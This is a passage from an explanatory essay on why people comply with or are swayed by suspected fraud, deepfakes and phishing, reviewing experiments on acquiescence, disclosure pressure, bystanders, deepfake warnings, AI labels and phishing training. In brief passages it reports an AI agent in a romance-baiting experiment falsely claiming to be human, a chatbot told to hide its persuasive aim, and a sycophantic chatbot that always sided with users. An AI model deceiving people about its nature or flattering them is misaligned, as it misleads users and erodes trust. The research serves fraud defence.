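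According to *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2017), by Daniel Walco and Jane Risen, showing that people set aside a doubt they admit to requires evidence that they have a faulty intuition, acknowledge that it is irrational, and follow it anyway. An earlier poster with the same title (Walco and Risen, 2016) describes three of their four experiments. In one, 150 people had to guess which of three envelopes contained $5. Some picked an envelope, wrote their name on it, and could then swap it for both of the others, which would double their chance of winning. The rest chose between one random envelope and the other two. Even among the 118 people who knew that two envelopes were the better bet, those who had signed an envelope were more likely to settle for one. Settling for one cost them an average of $1.67.

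In the fourth experiment, about American football, participants chose between punting, which gives the ball to the other team, and trying to keep it, which the statistics favoured. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* reports that 81 of 205 people felt punting was the better choice while recognising that the statistics favoured the other option. More than half of those 81 punted anyway. Across the four experiments, between 30% and just over 50% of people with a faulty intuition knowingly followed it. *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* (Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi, 2021) found this behaviour, known as acquiescence, in four further studies.

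Some of these people may not have thought they were making a mistake. Participants said which option was best "based only on reason", and someone can give the answer that the statistics support without believing that it applies to this team on this day. That explanation fits the envelope game less well because the game's odds are exact. But giving away the winning envelope might feel worse than never having picked it, and a person who pays $1.67 to avoid that regret may be getting what they want. Walco suggests that people give in to their intuition when ignoring it seems worse than ignoring reason. That makes acquiescence hard to distinguish from ordinary weighing of pros and cons.

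None of these experiments involved a deceptive request, so applying them to fraud takes some care. The participants had the right answer in front of them, whereas the recipient of a strange email has only a suspicion. Acquiescence could also protect people. An employee who feels that something is wrong with a payment request, but can't find a reason to refuse it, will save the money if she follows her feeling. She will pay if she feels that the request is from her boss and follows that feeling even though she thinks she should call back.

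### Taking the gamble

Some people go ahead because they think the possible gain is worth the risk. In research that the UK's Office of Fair Trading published in 2009, some scam victims reportedly recognised that an offer was doubtful and took it as a gamble. Unlike people who acquiesce, they did not think they were making a mistake.

The action threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose an email asks for a $30 fee to release a $10,000 prize. Ignoring a genuine offer would cost the recipient $10,000 and paying a fraudster would cost $30, so ignoring the email makes sense only if the recipient is more than 99.7% sure it is a scam (10,000/10,030). Someone who is 99% sure should therefore pay, if a 1% chance of a prize is realistic. That figure is almost certainly too high, since the true chance may be less than one in a million. A warning that raised this person's suspicion from 90% to 99%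 would not change what they did, because both figures are below the threshold.

This explanation fits lotteries and investment scams better than payment fraud, where the employee has no prize to win. It also relies on what victims say after losing money, when saying "I took a chance" may be less embarrassing than saying "I believed it".

### Innocent explanations

An odd voice can have several causes, and learning that one of them is present makes the others less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. In staged interviews by Wenger and colleagues, one interviewer spoke through a crude voice clone, and seven students said that hearing the interviewer was ill had settled any concern about the voice. One had found it "really kind of worrying" how sick the interviewer sounded. At least two students who had not heard this excuse came up with their own, one assuming the speaker had a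 cold and the other blaming a poor microphone.

Some of these explanations may be hindsight, and since every student complied, the interviews cannot show whether the excuse made a difference.

Explaining away a doubt is often sound reasoning, but it matters who supplies the explanation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls use a cloned voice. All 10 sound odd, and five of the fraudsters claim to have a cold. Of the 990 genuine callers, 20 sound odd because they have a cold and say so, and another 10 sound odd but give no reason.

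- If the voice is odd and the caller gives no excuse, the call is fake in 5 of 15 cases, or 33%.
- If the caller mentions a cold, it is fake in 5 of 25 cases, or 20%.
- If the listener already knows from someone else that the real person has a cold, the odd voice is no evidence of fraud, and the chance returns to 1%.

A listener who gives a caller's claim to have a cold the same weight as independent knowledge of the illness will therefore be far too trusting. If all ten fraudsters claimed to have colds, the claim would be a warning sign, and every odd-sounding caller who didn't make it would be genuine.

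Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined what happens when people voice their suspicion to whoever they suspect. They analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients and human counsellors at an Indian crisis helpline. In 1,157 of these (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Counsellors offered reassurance in 975 of the 1,157 conversations, with messages such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" The client then seemed less suspicious in 54.8% of cases and moved on without comment in another 27.6%. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered the client back to their problems without addressing the suspicion, and 47.8% of clients moved on. The rest kept asking, became hostile or left.

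Reassurance may have helped less than these figures suggest. A language model labelled the clients' reactions, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. The label "less suspicious" also covered clients who simply dropped the subject, so it is hard to distinguish from "moved on". With the two labels combined, 82% of clients let the matter go after reassurance, compared with 48% after evasion. But many clients in the evasive group may already have been frustrated. In 133 of the 182 evasive conversations, the suspicion apparently arose because the counsellor had not answered the client's questions, compared with 76 of the 975 reassuring ones.

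The clients were mistaken, as far as anyone knows, because the helpline does not allow counsellors to use AI in live chats. But the counsellors' denial was a poor reason to drop the suspicion. The AI agent in the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues also said it was human, and its partners believed it. A denial is evidence only if an honest party is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. One counsellor suggested looking at the organisation's website. That would be a better check if the client found the site independently, but it still would not show who was typing.

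### The insult of asking

Asking a caller to prove who they are implies that they may be lying. When Wenger and colleagues asked one student why they had not mentioned the strange voice, the student said, "well that would be quite the insult!" Others said it would have been uncomfortable or wrong to bring it up. The Ferrari executive apologised before he asked his question.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain measured how this kind of pressure affects real choices. They paired strangers in Pittsburgh, making one the adviser and the other the chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries for small prizes such as vouchers and chocolate bars. One lottery was better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But some advisers would win something only if the chooser picked the worse one, and most of them recommended it. When these advisers kept quiet about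 their incentive, 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the advisers had to disclose it.

Disclosure made people trust the advice less, as it should. Among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, average trust was 2.86 out of 5 with disclosure and 3.35 without it. But with disclosure, these choosers also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing.

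A later experiment told every chooser about the adviser's incentive but varied where the information came from and whether the adviser knew that the chooser had it. These are the results for the 96 choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery:

| How the chooser learned of the incentive | Trust in the advice (out of 5) | Discomfort at refusing (out of 5) | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
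| From the adviser | 2.69 | 3.73 | 92% |
| From the researchers, and the adviser knew | 2.78 | 2.83 | 72% |
| From the researchers, and the adviser did not know | 2.53 | 2.74 | 47% |

Compliance nearly doubled from the bottom row to the top, while trust did not differ significantly. This is some of the best evidence that whether people act on their doubt can depend on something other than how much they doubt. Discomfort was almost the same in the lower two rows, so it does not explain the whole pattern.

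Privacy also helped. In another experiment, 71% of choosers who had heard the adviser's disclosure picked the worse lottery in front of the adviser. Once the adviser had left and they could change their minds, the figure fell to 41%.

These people may have taken the worse lottery out of kindness, since they knew that a stranger would win a prize if they did and they gave up little. Sah and colleagues reply that choosers who heard a disclosure liked their advisers slightly less and were less pleased with their choice, which suggests reluctance rather than generosity. Even so, the experiment differs from a suspicious phone call, because someone who suspects a caller of fraud has no wish to help the caller earn a bonus.

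Fear of seeming distrustful is closer to what a fraud victim might feel. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, studied this fear on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 in cash or a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% took it. When he first admitted that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% took it. The share rose from 15% to 47% among women and hardly changed among men. Each group had only 21 to 25 men, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them.

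Following the man's advice cost passengers an average of 28 cents. In three experiments with imagined medical decisions, disclosure made people more anxious about seeming distrustful, but it reduced their willingness to follow the doctor's advice in two experiments and made no significant difference in the other. *Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people underestimate their embarrassment when they only imagine it. They may also be more willing to risk embarrassment when their health is at stake.

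A small change to the threshold formula shows why the stakes matter so much. Until now, the cost of refusing has counted only when the request is genuine, since nobody need regret insulting a fraudster. But a person on a call feels the discomfort before finding out which it is. If E is the cost of that discomfort, refusing costs (1 − p) × C + E on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + E)/(C + L)

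For the employee who would lose $100 by refusing a genuine request and $300 by obeying a false one, discomfort worth $100 raises the threshold for refusing from 25% to 50%. Discomfort worth $300 raises it to 100%, so she would comply even if she were certain of fraud. Such compliance is easy to imagine when the loss is 28 cents or a student ID number, but much harder when it is someone's savings. An employee paying with the company's money falls somewhere in between, because she bears all of the embarrassment while the company bears most of the loss.

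### When nobody else seems worried

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people respond to a possible emergency when others are present. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the researchers then released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

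According to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the experiment, 75% of participants who were alone left to report the smoke. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups. When the other two people were working for the researchers and ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it.

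FORRT's *Bystander Effect* summarises two explanations from Latané and Darley. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act. The other is social inhibition, in which uncertainty and the passive behaviour of others hold people back. Someone who sees two people calmly filling in a form may conclude that the smoke is harmless, which weakens the doubt itself. Someone who still thinks there is a fire but doesn't want to look foolish has a doubt but doesn't act on it. Reporting rates alone don't distinguish between these two cases.

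The podcast Skeptoid describes a study with a different result. In video footage of real public conflicts in three places, at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. Intervention was more likely when more people were there, whereas with the smoke it was less likely. The difference may be that a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could be steam or a heating fault. Most signs of fraud are similarly ambiguous.

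A fraudster can also supply bystanders who act calm. None of the fake colleagues on the Arup call seemed to find a secret transaction strange. In the staged interviews, a real interviewer treated the synthetic voice as normal. One student who had been suspicious said the interviewer's "obviously human presence" was a big part of why they had kept quiet.

Diffusion of responsibility can affect people who are alone if they believe others have seen the same thing. An employee who receives a suspicious email addressed to the whole department may delete it and assume that a colleague has told the IT team. Deleting the email protects the employee but not a colleague who has yet to open it. Diffusion of responsibility would not explain a payment like Arup's, where the fraudsters had asked one person to make the transfers and he had no reason to think anyone else would stop them.

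## Being influenced by content known to be fake

A fake video can also affect people when it contains no request for them to comply with. Someone might watch a forged confession, accept that it is forged, and still think worse of the person in it. An employee may lose something by refusing a manager, but a person filling in an anonymous survey loses nothing by disregarding a video.

### A forged confession

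Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video, seemingly filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admitted taking a bribe. Beforehand, some read a warning that this video was a deepfake, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others received no warning. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

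Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". They used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers. The first experiment compared only the control group with people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning. The average guilt rating was −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 in the other. The second experiment used every kind of warning and added a genuine video of an actor performing the same script.

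| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words obscured | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Genuine | General | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82% |
| Genuine | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 66% |

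Relative to the control group, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings. The general warning removed almost as much, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Both warnings also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine confession. The general warning may have done so by making people warier of relying on any video. The specific warning's effect suggests that a guilty official could benefit from falsely calling a genuine confession a deepfake.

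The third experiment used a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating a burger. People who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04 for whether it had happened, compared with 2.00 for people who saw a genuine version without a warning. The experiment had no control group that did not see the confession, so it cannot show how much of the 1.04 rating was due to the video.

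Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that most people relied on the deepfake despite the specific warning, but the majority was slim, at 84 of 159 (53%) across the three experiments.

### Did they really know it was fake?

Some of the people who relied on the video had said they thought it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group, and 28 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. In the second experiment, the 47 people who had read either warning and thought the deepfake was fake averaged 0.43, still well above the control group. The 30 such people in the third experiment averaged 0.67.

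However, many of them may have been far from certain, because the researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when summarising the answers. Suppose a viewer is 70% sure that the video is fake, would treat a genuine confession as proof, and would otherwise put the chance of Carter's guilt at 20%. That viewer would be right to raise the estimate to 44% (30% + 70% × 20%). Looking only at people who answered "definitely" would be a better test.

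Clark and Lewandowsky discuss two other explanations. Participants might have suspected that the warning was a trick, or they might have judged Carter guilty as they would a film villain, even though they knew the story was made up. The participants' written reasons gave no sign of either, but the researchers accept that the layers of fiction may have confused people about what counted as evidence. They also excluded viewers who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, some of whom may have stopped listening because they believed the warning.

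### What a fake can reasonably suggest

A fake can depict something that really happened, as a reconstruction in a documentary does. A forger may also choose a target who is already the subject of well-founded rumours. If forgers are twice as likely to fake a confession by a corrupt official as by an honest one, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an official is corrupt should raise that to 33% on learning that the official's confession was forged. But forgers could instead be more likely to target honest officials, since there is no real evidence to use against them. According to the warning about Carter, deepfakes show people saying things they did not say, which means the confession was fake but leaves open whether the bribe happened.

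Participants' written reasons suggest that at least some of them were not making this kind of inference. One person who rated Carter "definitely" guilty explained, "He admitted that he took the money", treating the confession as real.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a warning that also cast doubt on the claim itself. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who had only read about the crash did. In the second experiment, some participants heard a voiceover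 describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Those who heard this and were also warned were still influenced by the video about half as much as unwarned viewers who heard that she was a respected doctor.

These larger samples make the result more secure, but they don't settle whether the viewers were being irrational. The written account quoted the politician only as a commentator on the dangerous road, so the control group had no particular reason to suspect him. A viewer who thought the accusation was 90% likely to be false still had more reason to suspect him than the control group did. A fairer control group would read that somebody had made a deepfake accusing him, without watching it. If people who watched the deepfake gave higher guilt ratings than this group, the difference could not be explained by what people reasonably inferred from knowing that it existed.

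### Why corrected information keeps its influence

Long before deepfakes, psychologists had observed a similar phenomenon called the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's reasoning after a clear correction. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a classic experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which participants read a report that first blamed a warehouse fire on carelessly stored volatile materials and later retracted that explanation. Participants acknowledged the retraction but still drew on the original explanation when answering questions about the fire.

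Researchers measure the effect by comparing people who read a claim and its correction with people who read only the claim and people who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually makes people rely on the claim less, but often still more than people who never saw it.

*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* sets out several possible causes, more than one of which may be at work:

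- People build a causal story of what happened. A correction that removes the cause without supplying another leaves a gap, and they fall back on the old explanation to fill it.
- People may remember the claim without remembering the correction, or forget which of the two came from a reliable source.
- Repetition makes a claim familiar and easy to process, and people can mistake that ease for truth.

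Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that explicitly reminding readers of the original claim reduced its influence, even though the reminder repeated it. Reminders may help people see the contradiction and revise their account of the event.

The gap explanation fits the hit-and-run better than the bribe, because nobody else had been named as the driver. In the bribe case, Carter's confession did not explain any otherwise puzzling event. People who said, moments later, that the video was fake had probably not forgotten the correction. In the deepfake experiments, unlike the classic ones, the warning came before the video, so viewers had no established belief to revise.

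The effect is less consistent when people judge someone's character. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted claims still affect impressions of people. Such claims may have an effect mainly when they fit other information about the person.

### Doubted videos of real politicians

Experiments with real politicians avoid some of the problems of using a fictional suspect. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech.

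In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. Fact-checks made viewers believe the deepfakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week-long experiment. American viewers did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

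People can doubt a video without knowing it is fake, though. For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to explain their reactions to political deepfakes. When people distrusted a plausible one, they mostly said it was because the politician was insincere. A viewer who disbelieves a speech because the speaker seems to be lying has good reason to think less of the speaker.

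In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues report seven experiments in which 2,558 people saw or heard a stranger called Chris describe himself in either very positive or very negative terms. Among those who correctly identified a deepfake, attitudes toward Chris differed by about 2.2 standard deviations between the two versions, similar to the gap among viewers in general. But participants judged whether the recording was fake only after learning what deepfakes were, so some may not have suspected anything while forming their opinion of Chris. Participants also knew nothing else about him.

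### Labels on AI-written arguments

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument is a much weaker reason to disregard it than knowing that a confession is forged, because a sound argument remains sound whoever wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. Of the participants shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label changed the shift by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset any distrust, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages.

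Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative label. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw an "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and to conceal that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Knowing the hidden aim gave people reason to expect a one-sided selection of facts, but those facts could still be true, so the remaining shift need not be a mistake.

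Other research has found that AI labels do reduce influence. The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written rather than human-written. People can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it, but an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, measured beliefs directly. Its 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

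Labels also seem to matter for images, where the origin bears directly on whether the event shown happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The effects on willingness to share the images were somewhat weaker.

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot always took their side. Labels warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less. But the labels did not significantly change how right people thought they had been in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends.

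The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The two labels lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. They lowered people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These two effects were not statistically significant, but their confidence intervals include reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

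### Remembering the label

One measure of a label's success is whether people later remember which content was fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, then US president, each labelled "actual video" or "deepfake". When participants later saw the statements in writing, they correctly recalled the label for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips.

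Participants may have guessed some of their correct answers. The fake statements included outlandish ones, such as a proposal to rename the White House, that people could identify as fake without remembering a label. Participants who found the fake statements more believable were also worse at identifying which statements were fake.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether the labels protected Biden's reputation. Participants' average liking for him did not change significantly, from 3.68 out of 7 before the clips to 3.77 afterwards. People who remembered the labels better did not change their opinion more or less than others. Because no group saw the same clips unlabelled, we can't tell whether the labels prevented harm or the clips would have been harmless without them.

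Other experiments show that people can remember a label or correction and still be influenced. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that misinformation can affect people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember its correction. In the chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, but the chatbot still changed their views as much as it changed the views of people who saw no label.

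## What training and warnings change

Employers usually try to reduce phishing by training staff to recognise it and by putting warnings on suspicious emails. In large workplace trials, training has made little difference and has sometimes been associated with worse results. Warnings that appear just as someone is about to act have done better, and one recent experiment suggests that such warnings can change people's behaviour without making them noticeably more suspicious.

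### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare provider. In 2023, the provider sent more than 19,500 employees one fake email a month, using ten different emails in all. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

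The trial tested embedded training, which shows people a lesson as soon as they click a simulated phishing link. The organisation assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson that was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email.

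Averaged over the ten emails, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with training (about 12.0%, compared with 13.8% without it). UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports this as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking, which is easy to misread as the relative reduction, which was about an eighth. In a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower with training.

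The table shows the failure rates for five of the emails, with a simple average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the password email and 30.8% on the vacation email. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a 94% fall in click rate even if nobody had learned anything. Several earlier studies that credited training with reducing click rates had no untrained control group to rule out this kind of effect.

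Every employee also had to take an online security course once a year. How recently they had taken it was not significantly associated with whether they failed, though recent trainees failed slightly more often. The course may still have helped. Because everyone had to take it, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that lasted for years would look the same in these data as no benefit.

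Few people paid much attention to the embedded lessons. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and only 24% led to a completed lesson. The four training groups failed 15,332 tests in total, so at most about 3,700 of their roughly 15,800 members ever finished a lesson. The trial therefore shows what happens when an employer offers this training, but not what would happen if staff absorbed it.

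The average also includes people who had never seen a lesson because they had not yet clicked on anything. The share of employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% in the last. If it rose steadily, about 30% of the training groups had already seen a lesson when a typical later email arrived. If the whole benefit went to those people, their failure rate fell by five or six percentage points. That is a larger improvement than the average, but they would still have clicked on many phishing emails.

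Among people who received interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. Static lessons showed no such benefit, and each additional one a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that interactive lessons teach people something. If the benefit arose only because conscientious people finish more lessons, they argue, those who finished static ones should have done better too. But finishing a static lesson took little more than clicking a button at the bottom of the page, while finishing an interactive one meant answering every question, so the people who finished interactive lessons may already have been more careful.

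The trial recorded whether people clicked, but not whether they had doubts. Some of those who clicked probably noticed nothing odd, and others may have hesitated and then clicked anyway, as Alice did. These two groups would need different training, and the results don't show how large either one was.

### Training after a click at a Swiss company

Training did worse in an earlier trial by researchers at ETH Zurich. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake site. That half did something dangerous 2,730 times in all, compared with 2,155 times for the other half.

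The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page.

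*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by the same group, found that training helped, but apparently not because of what it taught. Lain, Jost and colleagues sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who failed a test saw a training page. Others got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither.

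Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) failed all three, compared with 0.7% (about one person) of those who saw only the training page and 1.5% (about two people) of those who got only the warning email. The email worked about as well as the training page, and people who received it clicked on fewer later links. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps by reminding people about phishing, but the email also threatened extra work and told the manager about the mistake.

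The study's 25 interviews support the idea that people did not lack knowledge. Almost none of the interviewees who had seen the training page had read it. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules, although they had fallen for all three emails. One interviewee had been "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad but had opened them anyway, perhaps expecting little harm from failing a company test.

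If training works mainly as a reminder, the timing of the tests could explain part of the difference between the two Swiss trials. One trial sent three emails in six weeks, so the last reminder may still have been fresh when they arrived. The other sent eight emails over 15 months, and most of those would have arrived after the reminder had faded. Fading would explain why training had no benefit in the longer trial, but not why people who received it did worse.

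The later trial also offered a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, but this did not increase reports, and several interviewees thought reporting was part of their job. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice made no detectable difference, but few people failed that often, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### A button for reporting suspicious emails

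The 15-month trial also gave employees a button to report suspicious emails, which is much easier than phoning the IT department. About 29% of participants used it at least once, and together they reported 9% of the simulated emails. They kept reporting at a steady rate throughout.

About 10% of the reports of a simulated email came within five minutes of its arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a phishing campaign aimed at 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, and that at least one would very probably arrive within five minutes, though their figures imply a chance of about 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

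The published accuracy of the reports, 68%, counts reports of the company's own simulated emails as correct. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% or so were phishing or otherwise malicious. Employees who doubted a real email were therefore usually wrong, but their mistakes made little extra work for the company because software sorted most of the reports and IT staff had to decide on only 689.

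A slight suspicion can be enough reason to report a message even when it is not enough to refuse the request, because reporting takes one click and does not insult the sender. A report also protects colleagues who noticed nothing. But reporting protects a company less when the fraudster has contacted only one person, as in most payment fraud, because no one else can raise the alarm.

### Training that works for a while

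Some trials of training have had better results. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student meta-analysis of experiments published from 2015 to 2021, found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect. Much of the favourable evidence on phishing training comes from laboratory studies, according to Ho and colleagues' review of earlier work. In one of these studies, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than almost anyone spent at UC San Diego Health.

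The benefit may also depend on testing people soon afterwards. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and that they could fix this by downloading software from an untrusted website. Of those who had not been part of an awareness campaign, 46% did as the caller asked, compared with 9% of those who had received the campaign a week before the call.

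That is a large effect, but 9% of such a small sample can only be one person in 11 or two in 22. The protection lasted only a week, according to a summary in *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls* (2023), by Hashmi, George and colleagues. Because the groups were so small, the study is better evidence that the benefit faded than of when.

In Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, many students complied with a scam caller just eight days after training. The researchers used chatbot exercises to teach one group of students in Lahore how scammers exploit authority. Another group attended a general lecture on scam calls. A caller then claimed to be from the university, said the student's fee records had gone missing, and asked for the student's father's name to restore them. Of the 50 students who answered the phone, 26 gave the name.

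The compliance rates were 48% for the chatbot group and 55% for the lecture group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed 356 people for a reliable comparison. Because both groups received some training, the experiment also can't show how many students would have complied without any. But eight days after a session on scam calls, about half of those who answered still gave a stranger the requested information.

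Knowledge from training seems to last longer than a week, but it does fade. In studies reviewed by Ho and colleagues, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training, then returned to their earlier level within four or five months, or within one month in another study. Repeating the training might therefore help, but Bullée warns in *Psychological manipulation*, CREST's summary of his research on social engineering, that repeating the same message over and over is also ineffective.

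### Warnings at the moment of action

A warning on the email itself does not require people to remember their training. Lain and colleagues sent simulated emails to 14,733 participants. A third of them saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and another third saw a longer warning that listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address. The published totals imply that people clicked on 10.1% of emails without a warning, 3.6% with the short one and 3.3% with the longer one.

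The short warning cut clicks by 64%, far more than training did at UC San Diego Health. Adding reasons to the warning made no significant difference. A short warning may be enough because it reminds people that phishing exists, which Wash found non-experts tend not to think of.

However, the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct. An automatic filter on ordinary email would also mark many genuine messages. Suppose an employee receives 10,000 emails in a year, 20 of them phishing, and the filter marks 90% of the phishing emails and 2% of the genuine ones. She would see 18 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. The 64% reduction would probably not last through a year of mostly false warnings.

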